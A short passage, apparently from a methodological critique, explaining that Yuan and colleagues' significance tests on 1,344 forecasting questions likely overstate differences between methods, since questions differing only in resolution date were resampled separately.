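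The same problem arises when researchers compare forecasting systems. When Yuan and colleagues resampled their data, they kept each question together with the variants they had generated from it. But their 1,344 questions from databases include some that differ only in their resolution date, and they resampled those separately. If a price is above some level in June, it is more likely to be above it in July. The effective number of questions is therefore smaller than 1,344, and the significance tests probably make the differences between methods look more certain than they are.
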